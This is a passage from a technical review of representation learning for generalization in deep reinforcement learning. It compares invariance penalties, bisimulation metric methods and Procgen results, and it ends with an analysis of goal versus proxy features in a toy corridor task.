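All of these results concern fixed datasets. A reinforcement learning agent collects its own data, and its behaviour affects the relations that the penalty compares. For example, an agent might walk straight to the coin in front of striped wallpaper, but first step left and back in front of spotted wallpaper. Cell 3 then has a value of 0.9 in the striped environment and 0.73 in the spotted one. A penalty on value estimates would treat the agent's position as an unreliable feature, even though the corridor works the same way in both environments.

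A model that predicts the immediate reward and next features from the current features and action avoids this problem, because neither relation depends on the policy if the features capture the state. This is a good reason to prefer Zhang and colleagues' approach to a penalty on values. Imitation learning avoids the problem differently. *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (2023) replaces the prediction error in each environment with an imitation error, so the agent's changing behaviour does not alter the target.

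Returns can also differ in scale between environments. If rewards are ten times larger in one environment, its squared errors grow by a factor of 100 and its squared slope by a factor of 10,000, so that environment dominates the penalty. Rescaling the returns helps, but it doesn't make environments equally predictable. A level with randomly moving enemies has noisier returns, so the equal-error penalty would be above zero even for the right features.

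Kamath and colleagues show that even the full invariance condition can lead to a poor choice of predictor when errors vary across environments. In their example, two predictors are both invariant. One has an error of 0.47 in every environment, while the other's error ranges from about 0.455 to 0.5. If the second predictor has the lower error in all the training environments, invariant risk minimization selects it, although its worst-case error is higher.

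Finally, environment labels are seldom available. The levels a game generates, for example, are not sorted by which feature might mislead an agent. Treating every level as its own environment gives a large E but little data per environment. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) reports that with too little data per environment, the gradient penalty can be close to zero even though the predictions are not invariant, and that this can happen even when environments outnumber spurious features. Another option is to learn the grouping. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes a method for this called ZIN, which assumes that the training data mix a fixed number of distinct basic environments.

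Grouping levels at random keeps an invariance penalty from detecting spurious features. If 2% of levels have the coin in cell 1 and a designer randomly splits all the levels into two large groups, about 2% of each group will have the coin there. Going right then predicts reward equally well in both groups, just as x₂ predicts y equally well in A and B when its noise is the same in both.

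## Does the bisimulation loss itself filter out distractions?

Bisimulation doesn't depend on environment labels, and in an exogenous block MDP the exact metric removes the noise completely. The proof is by induction on the iterations that compute the metric, starting from distance 0 for every pair. Suppose that after some iteration, any two images of the same controllable state are at distance 0. For every action, the two images have the same reward and the same probabilities of reaching each next controllable state. An optimal transport plan can therefore match next images that show the same controllable state. These are at distance 0 by assumption, so the original two images stay at distance 0 in the next iteration.

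The deep methods only approximate a policy-dependent or sampled version of the bisimulation metric, and most of them also use other losses, which may filter out some of the distractions.

### When the policy reacts to the noise

For the policy-dependent metric, the proof also requires the policy to give the same action probabilities in both images. Luo and colleagues prove that the distance is then 0, but show that even an optimal policy can violate this condition.

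Their counterexample can be adapted to the corridor by adding a second coin, worth 0.9, in cell 2 and letting either coin end the episode. With γ = 0.9, an agent in cell 3 can step left for 0.9 at once, or step right twice for a reward of 1, which is also worth 0.9 after discounting. A policy that goes left in front of striped wallpaper and right in front of spotted wallpaper is therefore optimal. Under this policy, the two images of cell 3 have the same value, but the distance between them is 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. An encoder that reproduces this distance has to keep information about the wallpaper.

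Exact ties like this are probably rare. SAC, which most of these methods build on, also gives the agent a bonus for acting randomly, so its ideal policy would mix the two actions in the same way whatever the wallpaper. But a policy in training is not ideal. This makes the method somewhat circular, because the loss's target ignores the wallpaper only if the policy already does, and the loss is supposed to help the policy do that.

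The implementations depart further from the theory. They compare rewards from stored steps taken by older versions of the policy, and most rely on a learned transition model, which has its own errors. The published code for Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC) also differs from the paper by replacing any difference below 1 with half its square, so a reward difference of 0.2 counts as only 0.02.

### Runaway distances and collapse

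In *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, Mete Kemertas and Tristan Aumentado-Armstrong identified two ways in which DBC's features can go wrong.

The features can grow without limit. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the true distance between two states is at most 1/(1 − γ), or 100 for γ = 0.99, but nothing keeps a learned transition model's predictions within this limit. Suppose the model places the next features of two states 2% further apart than their present features. If the rewards are equal, the target is 0.99 × 1.02, or about 1.01, times the present distance, so each round of training pushes the features further apart when it should draw them together. The researchers observed this growth in a cart-pole task with sparse rewards. To prevent it, they shrink any feature vector longer than half the limit to that length, and do the same to the model's predictions.

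The features can also collapse to a single point. An agent that always steps left in the corridor never reaches the coin in cell 5, so it earns the same reward everywhere and the policy-dependent distance between any two cells is 0. (The exact metric still separates them because it also accounts for stepping right.) When transitions are deterministic, the average distance between the states a policy visits equals their average difference in reward divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99 and an average difference of 0.001, the average distance is 0.1, a thousandth of the maximum. An encoder that reproduces such distances gives the policy nearly identical features for different states, which makes it harder for the agent to find the reward that would separate them.

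Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong try to prevent collapse by giving the agent a bonus for reaching states that its transition model predicts badly. They also add a one-step inverse model, which keeps information about the agent's actions even when there is no reward.

They tested the repairs on a cart-pole task that gave reward in only 1% of the usual range of pole angles, with random numbers added to the physical measurements. DBC struggled at every noise level. SAC solved the task only without noise, while DBC with the length limit and the bonus solved it with and without noise. When the input was images with video backgrounds, the repaired method clearly beat DBC but learned only slightly faster than SAC. An exploration bonus helps an agent find sparse rewards regardless of its encoder, so these experiments are better evidence that DBC was fragile than that a repaired metric filters out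 noise.

### A measure of filtering

Return alone can't show what an encoder has discarded, so Luo and colleagues also measured the features directly. They compared five metric methods (DBC, DBC with the length limit, MICo, SimSR and RAP) with plain SAC and DeepMDP. Neither of the last two has a metric loss, but DeepMDP does use reward prediction and self-prediction.

The study covers 370 combinations of task and noise from the DeepMind Control Suite. In 20 tasks, the agent receives physical measurements along with up to 128 random numbers. In 14 others, it receives images whose background takes up 93% to almost 100% of the pixels. The background is plain, a still picture or driving video (each in grey or colour), or random noise that changes at every step. The researchers ran each agent 12 times per combination on measurements and five times on images.

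Their measure is the denoising factor:

denoising factor = (N − P) / (N + P)

P is the average distance between the features of two observations that share a controllable state but differ in noise, and N is the same average for two observations drawn at random. If images of the same cell with different wallpapers are 0.5 apart on average and random pairs are 2 apart, the factor is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. A factor of 1 means that the noise has no effect on the features. A factor of 0 means that observations differing only in noise are as far apart, on average, as random pairs.

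A high factor doesn't guarantee useful features. An encoder that recorded only whether the agent was in the left or right half of the corridor would also score 1, even if the agent needed to know its exact cell. Interpreting the factor therefore also requires looking at the return.

### How much normalization explains

SimSR had the best return and the best denoising on most tasks with physical measurements, and RAP had the best return on most image tasks. DBC came last overall. The strongest noise of this kind in the study was 32 random numbers with standard deviation 8. Under it, SimSR averaged 843 over the 20 tasks, DeepMDP 506, SAC 502 and DBC 304. Adding the length limit raised DBC's average to 642, which supports the diagnosis of unstable features.

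SimSR, however, scales every feature vector to length 1, while most of the methods it was compared with had no normalization on these tasks. Luo and colleagues therefore added layer normalization to the encoders. It shifts and rescales each feature vector so that its entries have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then applies a learned scale and shift to each feature. The table shows scores before and after this change under the same strong noise. The last column averages the six tasks they tried it on.

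| Method | Finger, turn (hard) | Four-legged robot, run | Six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 178 → 496 | 234 → 484 | 435 → 546 |
| DeepMDP | 168 → 926 | 381 → 891 | 364 → 790 |
| DBC | 98 → 96 | 220 → 291 | 226 → 312 |
| DBC with length limit | 415 → 473 | 433 → 510 | 520 → 570 |
| MICo | 207 → 335 | 418 → 467 | 411 → 516 |
| RAP | 111 → 201 | 441 → 687 | 399 → 491 |
| SimSR | 885 → 917 | 847 → 833 | 776 → 772 |

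DeepMDP, which has no metric loss, does as well as SimSR when it uses layer normalization. SimSR also has a self-prediction loss, and a simplified version of SimSR performed much worse without that loss.

Comparing DeepMDP with DBC gives even stronger evidence against the metric. In this study, DBC is essentially DeepMDP with a bisimulation loss added. With layer normalization in both, DeepMDP averaged 790 and DBC averaged 312. Luo and colleagues took most of their settings from earlier work on images, so a different weight on the loss might have hurt performance less. Still, it is hard to credit DBC's metric with filtering out noise when the agent does so much better without it.

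The metric is also expensive. On images, DBC's updates took twice as long as SAC's, while DeepMDP's took 1.4 times as long.

### The customary test was too easy

Most earlier papers on bisimulation tested their agents with grey videos in the background. Luo and colleagues found that these backgrounds were barely harder for SAC and DeepMDP than plain ones. On the pole swing-up task, SAC scored 855 with either background. With video, it did worse on the walking task (650, down from 786) but better on catching a ball in a cup (962, up from 795), though scores varied widely between runs.

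DBC's score fell sharply with grey video, from 659 to 147 on the walking task and from 838 to 0 on the finger-spinning task. In its original experiments, by contrast, DBC had its clearest advantage over other methods with natural video.

The researchers also tested agents with background videos that had not appeared in training. SAC's performance dropped little when the training and test videos were both grey, so they questioned whether a metric loss is needed in that setting. New colour videos were considerably harder. All the methods struggled when trained with one still picture as the background and tested with another. This is expected, because a bisimulation loss can pull two images of the same state together only if training includes images of that state with different backgrounds.

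Random noise in every pixel was the hardest background. Among the tasks with physical measurements, the hardest setting used a random matrix to mix the measurements with the random numbers, so every input contained noise. All seven agents got worse in this setting as the noise grew, even with layer normalization, but DeepMDP and SimSR held up relatively well.

### The metric loss on its own

These scores still come from encoders that several losses trained together. The agents also followed different policies and so visited different states, which affects the denoising factor. To remove both problems, Luo and colleagues had a SAC agent collect the data and trained a second, isolated encoder on that data. The agent never used the isolated encoder's features. For the metric methods, only the metric loss updated this encoder. If a method needed a transition model, they trained one on the encoder's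 features but didn't let the model's loss update the encoder.

On the six selected tasks, the metric losses alone removed some noise, but less than a self-prediction loss alone. Layer normalization widened the difference because it helped the self-prediction encoders a lot and the metric encoders only modestly. Training the isolated encoder on both kinds of loss generally did not improve denoising over self-prediction alone. MICo's denoising factor stayed low, as its nonzero self-distances would suggest.

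This is the most direct evidence on the question, and it goes against the metric loss. But the noise in these tasks was new at every step, which favours self-prediction. A network that has to predict its own next features gains nothing by encoding noise it can't predict. In a video, however, the present frame helps to predict the next one, so a self-prediction loss doesn't penalize an encoder for keeping the frames.

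### Noise that can be predicted

Bastankhah and colleagues found that predictable noise is a problem for DBC too. They ran DBC's original code in a two-dimensional maze and added five noise values to the agent's position. The features varied much less with the noise than with the position when the noise was independent from step to step, but they became considerably more sensitive to the noise when it was correlated over time.

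They trace this to the transition model. Suppose the encoder lets some noise through, so that the features of two observations of the same position are 1 apart. If the noise is new at every step, the model makes the same prediction for both, the target is 0, and the loss removes the noise. If 95% of the noise carries over to the next step, the predicted features are 0.95 apart, and with γ = 0.99 the target is 0.94. The loss then shrinks the difference by only 6% each time the encoder matches its target, so even a slight effect from another loss can keep the noise in the features. In the experiment, the transition model's predictions became sensitive to the noise in nearly the same pattern as the features did, which fits this account.

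It could also help explain DBC's poor results with grey video. On the walking task, DBC scored 503 and 635 with still pictures, which don't change during training, but only 147 with moving ones. But DeepMDP and SimSR also learn transition models, and they scored 869 and 908 on the same task with the same kind of video, so predictable noise doesn't ruin every method that predicts its own features. The maze experiment doesn't show that the metric loss was at fault either, because DBC's self-prediction loss also trained the encoder. Bastankhah and colleagues favour a rival approach, empowerment, and present the test as a challenge to bisimulation's assumptions, not as a full comparison of performance.

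### What the successful metric methods owe to the metric

Metric methods took first place on both kinds of task in the large study, but RAP's lead on images is poor evidence for the metric. RAP measures distances between features as MICo does, but its published settings cut the weight on the angle between feature vectors from 0.1 to 0.000001. Luo and colleagues note that this almost disables metric learning. What remains of the loss mostly controls the lengths of the feature vectors. RAP also differed from most of the other agents in using 100 features instead of 50 and half the learning rate.

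RAP scored highest even with plain backgrounds, where there was nothing to filter out. It averaged 801 over the 14 image tasks, and the next best method, MICo, averaged 707. About half of that lead came from one task, in which an arm has to reach a target. RAP scored 930 there, and no other method exceeded 606.

SimSR's lead on physical measurements is more impressive, but DeepMDP matched SimSR once both had normalized features. The metric may help SimSR, but it isn't necessary for that level of performance.

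There is better evidence that the revised metric of Zhang, Wang and colleagues has an effect of its own. They tested the original and revised losses in the same agent, DrQ-v2, so the gains over the original losses come from the revision. The revised versions also outperformed the originals on three robot-arm tasks from another benchmark, Meta-World. But the scenes had no distractions, so the gains may have nothing to do with filtering. To find out, someone would have to train the same agent with and without the revised loss on tasks with colour videos in the background, use layer normalization and self-prediction in both versions, and compare the denoising factors.

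Similar gains are possible without a bisimulation metric. On the nine Control Suite tasks, DrQ-v2 averaged 401, and the revised losses raised this to 527 for MICo and 513 for SimSR. TACO, which trains the features of a state and a sequence of actions to match the features of the state that follows, averaged 560. It scored higher than the revised MICo on six of the nine tasks and higher than the revised SimSR on seven, although Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe their results as comparable or superior to TACO's. Their method is simpler, as they stress, with fewer parts than TACO.

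## Do these methods help in procedurally generated games?

An encoder could filter out every background in Procgen and still leave most of the generalization problem unsolved, because a new level usually changes the right actions as well as the scenery. By contrast, a video playing behind a simulated robot doesn't change how the robot should move.

Most studies use Procgen's easy setting, with 200 training levels per game and 25 million training steps. To average over games that keep score differently, Cobbe and colleagues convert each return R to

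(R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

where R_min and R_max are constants for each game, chosen so that nearly all results fall between 0 and 1.

In 2020, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents with PPO on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, for 200 million steps on the hard setting. Agents overfitted strongly to the small sets in almost every game, and closing the generalization gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, adding levels beyond a certain point even raised the return on the training levels. The researchers think a large set of levels acts as a curriculum.

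A generator can produce 10,000 levels as easily as 200, so the limit of 200 is artificial. It represents tasks where each new environment takes time or money to create. In those tasks, a better encoder could be worth having even if more environments would work just as well.

### Separating the policy from the value estimate

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, traced part of the overfitting to the value estimate. They compared two levels of the game Ninja that open with the same scene in different colours. The right move is the same in both, but a PPO agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50. Finishing earns a reward of 10, so with a discount factor of γ = 0.999 the opening is worth 9.76 in the short level and 9.51 in the long one. The agent sees only part of the level, so it can predict this difference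 only by recognizing the level, for instance from its black or blue background. Since the policy and the value estimate usually share an encoder, the policy can learn to depend on the background too.

If the policy and value function have separate networks, the policy's encoder learns very little without the value loss, because the policy's own training signal is sparse and noisy. So Raileanu and Fergus also train the policy network to predict the advantage, which is how much more return an action brings than following the current policy would. Moving right should have a similar advantage in both Ninja levels, however many steps remain.

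Their full method, IDAAC, adds an adversary. The policy network maximizes

policy objective + exploration bonus − 0.25 · (A(x, a) − Â)² − 0.001 · L

A is the predicted advantage, and Â is the advantage computed with the separate value network. The last term, L, involves a classifier D that receives the features of two observations from the same episode and estimates the probability that the first one came earlier:

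L = −½ log D(φ(xᵢ), φ(xⱼ)) − ½ log(1 − D(φ(xᵢ), φ(xⱼ)))

L is lowest, at 0.69, when D outputs 0.5, and rises to 1.20 when D gives one order a probability of 90%. D is trained to predict the order correctly, while the encoder is trained to keep D's output near 0.5, so the features should no longer indicate how far the episode has run. The invariance programme used a similar classifier on images of the cheetah, but this method removes information about time instead of the environment, so it needs no environment labels.

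The main competing augmentation method was UCB-DrAC, from *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Given a list of image alterations, it tracks the recent returns after using each one. At every update, it adds a bonus for alterations it has seldom tried and picks the one with the highest total. It then trains the policy and value estimate to give similar outputs for the original and altered images. This automates some of the trial and error in choosing an augmentation, although a person still writes the list. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022), attempts to learn the choice with a second network have been less promising.

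Each score below is an average over all 16 games and ten runs, scaled so that PPO scores 100. DAAC is IDAAC without the adversary. Phasic policy gradient (PPG) extends PPO by training the policy and the value estimate in partly separate phases.

| Method | Training levels | Unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| UCB-DrAC | 118.9 | 139.7 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
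| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

IDAAC clearly beat PPO and UCB-DrAC, but its adversarial invariance loss added only 1.4 points, and the standard deviation across runs was about 6. Nearly all of the gain came from separating the policy and value networks and predicting the advantage. Both changes seem to matter, since agents did worse in further tests when the policy network predicted values instead of advantages, or when one network predicted both. IDAAC is therefore weak evidence for invariance losses, even though later papers describe it as the leading invariance-based method.

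IDAAC's gains over PPO were uneven. It raised the score on unseen levels from 3.7 to 18.5 in BigFish and from 5.2 to 23.3 in Plunder, but the median improvement across the 16 games was about 36%. In Maze, PPO scored 9.1 on training levels and 5.5 on new ones, while IDAAC scored 6.4 and 5.6. IDAAC's generalization gap there was smaller (0.8 versus 3.6) almost entirely because it did worse in training.

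### Direct tests of bisimulation are scarce

Bisimulation papers rarely use Procgen. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, for instance, did not test their revised metric on it. The main direct comparison is in *Cross-Trajectory Representation Learning for Zero-Shot Generalization in RL* by Mazoure, MacAlpine and colleagues (2021). They added Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC) and policy similarity embeddings to PPO and trained on 200 easy levels for 8 million steps, with ten runs per game.

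They also tested their own method, CTRL, which they describe as a kind of bisimulation without rewards. CTRL represents a stretch of play by the features of a few observations and the actions taken there. It clusters these representations and trains the encoder to predict each one's neighbours in nearby clusters. Only the clustering and prediction losses train the encoder, while the reinforcement learning loss trains the layers above it.

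The table gives returns on unseen levels for six games, and the last row covers all 16.

| Game | PPO | PPO + DBC | PPO + policy similarity | PPO + CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FruitBot | 12.4 | 7.6 | 1.1 | 13.3 |
| Miner | 8.7 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| StarPilot | 4.7 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| CoinRun | 8.3 | 7.9 | 7.3 | 8.7 |
| Maze | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| Heist | 2.7 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Games won against PPO | – | 1 | 1 | 13 |

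DBC lowered the score in every game except Heist. The Ninja example suggests a reason. The rewards in the two levels arrive at different times, so the reward differences add up instead of canceling. The policy-dependent distance between the two openings is therefore 9.76 + 9.51 = 19.27, although their values differ by only 0.25. A loss that reproduces this distance pushes the encoder to separate the levels more strongly than a value loss does.

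The result for policy similarity embeddings is harder to interpret. The method needs policies to compare, so Mazoure and colleagues trained a separate expert for each of the first 40 levels of every game, which took 20 million extra steps per game. The embeddings did no better with these experts than with random policies, which gave higher scores in nine of the 16 games. If the embeddings had captured which states call for the same action, the experts should have helped. The researchers suspect that the similarity metric, which they took from the original paper, is poorly suited to Procgen.

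The short training budget in this comparison is another reason for caution. DAAC beat PPO in only six games here, but it did far better than PPO after 25 million steps in Raileanu and Fergus's experiments. The table therefore reflects early learning more than the performance each method can eventually reach.

There is even less evidence on the other programmes. None of the Procgen comparisons by Raileanu and Fergus, Mazoure and colleagues, or Zisselman and colleagues includes invariant risk minimization or a multistep inverse model.

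### When an agent should doubt itself

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that no representation can fully solve the generalization problem, because an agent that has seen only a few levels should act differently from one that knows the game. They imagine a robot looking for the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can read a map, or it can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time. In the training zoos, the robot learns to read every map perfectly, so training favours using the map. In new zoos, the robot does better by looking through the windows if it misreads more than 5% of the maps.

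The same thing can happen in the corridor. Suppose the coin may be in cell 1 or cell 5, and the agent misjudges the coin's position in 30% of unseen images. An agent that always trusts its judgement will sometimes walk to the wrong end and keep pushing against the wall, so its average return is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. An agent that turns round when it finds no coin reaches the other end on its sixth step, for a return of 0.9⁵ = 0.59, which raises the average to 0.81. Neither agent misjudges the position in training, so both earn 0.9 and the training reward does not favour learning to turn round.

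Ghosh and colleagues formalize this by treating the true environment M as hidden. The training data D leave many environments possible, each with a probability P(M | D). At the start of an episode, chance picks one of them, and the agent sees the state but not which environment it is in. They call this problem an epistemic POMDP, a partially observable decision process whose hidden part is what the agent has not learned. If the prior probabilities are right, a policy's expected return at test time is its return in this problem:

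J(π) = average of J_M(π) over environments M drawn from P(M | D)

The best policy for new levels may therefore need to act partly at random or use memory of what has already failed, even when every image shows the complete state.

The effect appears in a game where an agent guesses what a picture shows until it is right. On some new pictures, a standard agent repeated the same wrong guess forever. An agent that tried answers in order of likelihood performed equally well in training and better on new pictures.

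A better encoder would still help by making misjudgements rarer. Hedging deals with the ones that remain, so the two approaches need not compete.

### Exploring unfamiliar mazes

In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) make a more specific case against relying on invariance. They hid the walls and the goal in Maze, removing nearly everything specific to a level from the image. An agent with memory could still work out which training maze it was in by bumping into walls, and then follow a memorized route. Such an agent, trained on 128 mazes, solved 85% of them but did about as well as random play on new ones.

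The bisimulation relation can't help much in Maze either. The agent can walk to any part of a maze, so two positions in different mazes are bisimilar only if the layouts match. An encoder that preserves everything bisimulation requires therefore has to keep the whole layout, and the agent would still lack a general way to find a route through it.

Zisselman and colleagues found that exploration carries over to new levels much better than reward-seeking. They trained a policy with memory to visit as many different states as possible by rewarding it for reaching states whose images differed from those earlier in the episode. After training on 200 mazes, this policy had a generalization gap of 1.7% on its exploration reward, compared with 38.8% for an agent trained to reach the goal. This is probably because the best way to explore a maze doesn't depend on where the goal is, so there is less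 to memorize.

Their method, ExpGen, combines the exploring policy with ten networks trained for reward:

1. Each of the ten networks proposes an action.
2. If enough of them agree, the agent takes that action.
3. If not, the exploring policy takes over for a random number of steps, which prevents the agent from going back and forth between two states.

LEEP, an earlier method from Ghosh and colleagues, also trains several policies but in effect acts at random when they disagree. The table shows returns on unseen levels after 25 million steps, averaged over ten runs. Solving a level of Maze or Heist earns 10, so a score of 8.3 means the agent solved 83% of the levels.

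| Game | PPO | UCB-DrAC | IDAAC | LEEP | ExpGen | ExpGen + IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 6.3 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Jumper | 5.8 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| BigFish | 2.9 | 9.2 | 18.5 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Plunder | 7.8 | 8.3 | 23.3 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 23.6 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 2.8 |

ExpGen more than doubled the best earlier invariance or augmentation score in Heist, and its improvement in Maze was also far larger than the differences between runs. Random hedging was much less useful. LEEP scored higher than PPO in Maze, Heist and BigFish but lower in the other 13 games, including StarPilot, where it scored 3.2 and PPO scored 24.9.

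When the ten reward-seeking networks use IDAAC instead of PPO, the agent keeps most of ExpGen's gains in Maze and Heist and all of IDAAC's in BigFish and Plunder. This supports the view that the games pose different problems, and that Maze and Heist need something other than features that ignore the scenery. But ExpGen trains eleven networks instead of one, and exploring can do harm. With PPO, ExpGen did worse than plain PPO in Plunder, and Zisselman and colleagues warn that in some domains a wrong exploratory action could be disastrous.

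### Simpler changes that work

*Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein et al., 2025) improved results on Procgen by adding one layer to the usual image encoder, the IMPALA network. IMPALA ends with 32 feature maps of 8 by 8 cells and feeds all 2,048 values into a layer with 256 outputs, which holds 84% of the network's 626,256 parameters. Impoola's extra layer first averages each map to a single number, so the large layer receives only 32 inputs. The researchers got the idea from a programming mistake that had shrunk the large layer to a tiny fraction of its size, after which the agent still played well.

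Across all 16 games, the largest Impoola network scored 17% higher on unseen levels than the largest IMPALA network, with 35% fewer parameters. Impoola's averaging makes the output depend less on where an object appears, much as random-shift augmentation does. The gains were largest in games where the view doesn't follow the agent, which fits that explanation. Impoola also did better when agents trained on the full range of levels, so part of the benefit probably comes from easier learning rather than better generalization.

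Tuning can matter even more. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2020 competition in which agents had 200 levels and 8 million steps for each of 20 games, four of them hidden from the entrants. The organizers' PPO baseline had a normalized score of 0.200 on unseen levels. The runner-up also used PPO but reached 0.529 by penalizing large weights and carefully tuning the settings and network size. The winner used PPG and random shifts and scored 0.608, so tuned PPO achieved about four fifths of the winner's improvement over the baseline. The runner-up had also tried augmentation, but it didn't help.

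In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) propose another explanation for poor generalization. An agent's data change as its policy improves, and they suspect that early data leave lasting flaws in the features. They tested this on an image classification task by giving a network wrong labels at first and gradually correcting them. Its final training accuracy barely fell, but its test accuracy dropped considerably, even after long training on correct labels. They propose periodically training a fresh network to copy the agent's outputs, then continuing with the copy. This raised average returns on unseen levels across six Procgen games, and in Climber it did so without raising the return on training levels.

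None of these changes compares environments or measures distances between states. A representation loss that improves on an untuned PPO agent by 20% or 30% may therefore be correcting a weakness that a pooling layer or a weight penalty would correct more simply.

### Scores that random play can match

In the September 2026 study that used random play as a reference point, Keshari trained PPO on eight games for 8 million steps, with six runs per game, and compared two ways of choosing actions at test time. A sampled action follows the policy's probabilities, while a greedy one is always the most probable. These are some of the returns on unseen levels:

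| Game | Random play | Sampled actions | Greedy actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |

In Heist, the trained agents solved about 29% of new levels and random play about 32%, a difference that isn't statistically significant. In Miner, the same networks scored five times as much as random play when their actions were sampled, but half as much as random play when their actions were greedy.

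Keshari suggests that greedy agents repeat an action that isn't working, though the study doesn't isolate the cause. A team in the 2020 competition saw their agent get stuck this way, choosing a wrong action again when it left the image unchanged. Sampling is a crude form of the hedging that Ghosh and colleagues recommend, so the Miner result fits their argument. But greedy actions did better in FruitBot, so neither rule is best everywhere. Of twelve published Procgen codebases that Keshari checked, eleven test agents on unseen levels. All eleven sample the actions of their policy-gradient agents, but nine don't explicitly set this rule in the evaluation code.

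The agents in this study were weak, with a mean normalized score of 0.19 on unseen levels. They had about a third of the usual training steps, only 16 parallel copies of the game, and no reward normalization, so the results don't show that fully trained agents play at random. However, the longer Heist runs, with 25 million steps and 256 parallel copies, still scored only 3.00 on unseen levels.

Small differences in Heist scores are hard to interpret because random play scores 3.15. PPO scores 2.4 and both IDAAC and UCB-DrAC score 3.5, so an apparent improvement of 46% may only be a change from slightly below random play to slightly above it. DBC beats PPO only in Heist, by 3.3 to 2.7, and those scores are also close to random play. These scores come from different test procedures, so the comparison with random play is approximate, but ExpGen's 7.4 is well above it.

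The choice of test levels adds further noise. Keshari compared two encoders in Heist on three random draws of levels, using the same trained networks each time. The p-value for the difference in the encoders' scores on unseen levels ranged from 0.028 to 0.27, so a claim of improvement could depend on which levels were drawn.

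## What each abstraction keeps of a goal and of its proxy

The CoinRun agent's value estimate depended on the wall at the end of the level instead of the coin. Removing the wall from the agent's features would have eliminated that mistake, but the agent also needs to know where the walls are in order to move. Other proxies are decorative, and an encoder can drop them without losing anything the agent needs.

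The corridor can contain both kinds. Its right-hand wall stops the agent. Suppose a poster also hangs behind cell 5 in every training level and affects neither movement nor reward. "Go to the coin", "go to the wall" and "go to the poster" then all lead the agent to cell 5.

Several of the proxies in earlier experiments were useful. The agents that hoarded keys needed some of them to open chests, and the opponent's paddle in Pong returns the ball. An abstraction that deleted the keys or the paddle would make these games harder to play.

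### Three encoders with the same loss

Suppose one encoder outputs the direction and number of steps from the agent to the coin, a second does the same for the last cell before the right-hand wall, and a third for the poster. In a training level, all three output "2 to the right" when the agent is in cell 3 and "1 to the right" when it is in cell 4. They agree on every training image, so any loss computed from their features, including a bisimulation loss, is the same for all three. If the coin moves to cell 1, the first encoder outputs "2 to the left" from cell 3, while the other two still output "2 to the right".

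Efroni and colleagues build this limit into their definition of restricted bisimulation. It has to satisfy the usual conditions only for states that occur in the data, because the data contain no information about other states. Which of the three encoders training finds depends on the network's inductive bias.

### Exact bisimulation keeps the coin and the wall

Now suppose the data include every position of the coin and the poster. Exact bisimulation drops the poster's position, since moving the poster changes no reward or transition. It has to keep the coin's position because a step right from cell 3 earns 1 if the coin is in cell 4 and nothing if it is in cell 2.

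It also has to keep the agent's position relative to the wall. Suppose one agent is in cell 4 with its coin in cell 1, and another is in cell 5 with its coin in cell 2. Both coins are three steps to the left, and with γ = 0.9 both states are worth 0.81. If both agents step right once and then keep stepping left, the first moves to cell 5 and reaches its coin on the fifth step, while the second bumps into the wall, stays in cell 5 and reaches its coin on the fourth. The rewards arrive on different steps, so the distance between the two states is 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ = 1.39. An encoder that recorded only where the coin lies relative to the agent would wrongly merge them.

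The policy therefore receives both the goal and the proxy, and the abstraction does not determine which one it pursues. If someone trained an encoder on all coin positions, froze it, and then trained a policy with the coin always in cell 5, that policy could still learn to go right. Training the policy on the varied levels as well would correct this, but the correction would come from the levels rather than the abstraction.

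### A policy-dependent metric can hide the goal

Deep methods usually approximate the policy-dependent metric, which compares only the rewards that the current policy collects. Castro's *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) shows that when the policy and environment are both deterministic, the distance between two states is the difference in their rewards plus γ times the distance between their next states. The calculations below apply this rule to the corridor and do not come from Castro's paper.

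Suppose the policy is "go right", the agent is in cell 4, and the coin is in either cell 2 or cell 3. In both cases, the agent moves to cell 5 and then keeps pushing against the wall, earning nothing at any step. If D is the distance between the two states once the agent is in cell 5, then D = 0 + 0.9 · D, so D = 0. The distance when the agent is in cell 4 is therefore 0 + 0.9 · 0 = 0.

An agent that went left would earn 1 immediately with the coin in cell 3, but one step later with the coin in cell 2, so the second state is worth 0.9. The exact metric puts the two states 1.9 apart. The policy-dependent metric puts them 0 apart, which is consistent with its bound because the bound covers only the values of the current policy, and "go right" earns nothing in either state. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes more generally that neither bisimilarity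 nor equivalence under a policy implies the other.

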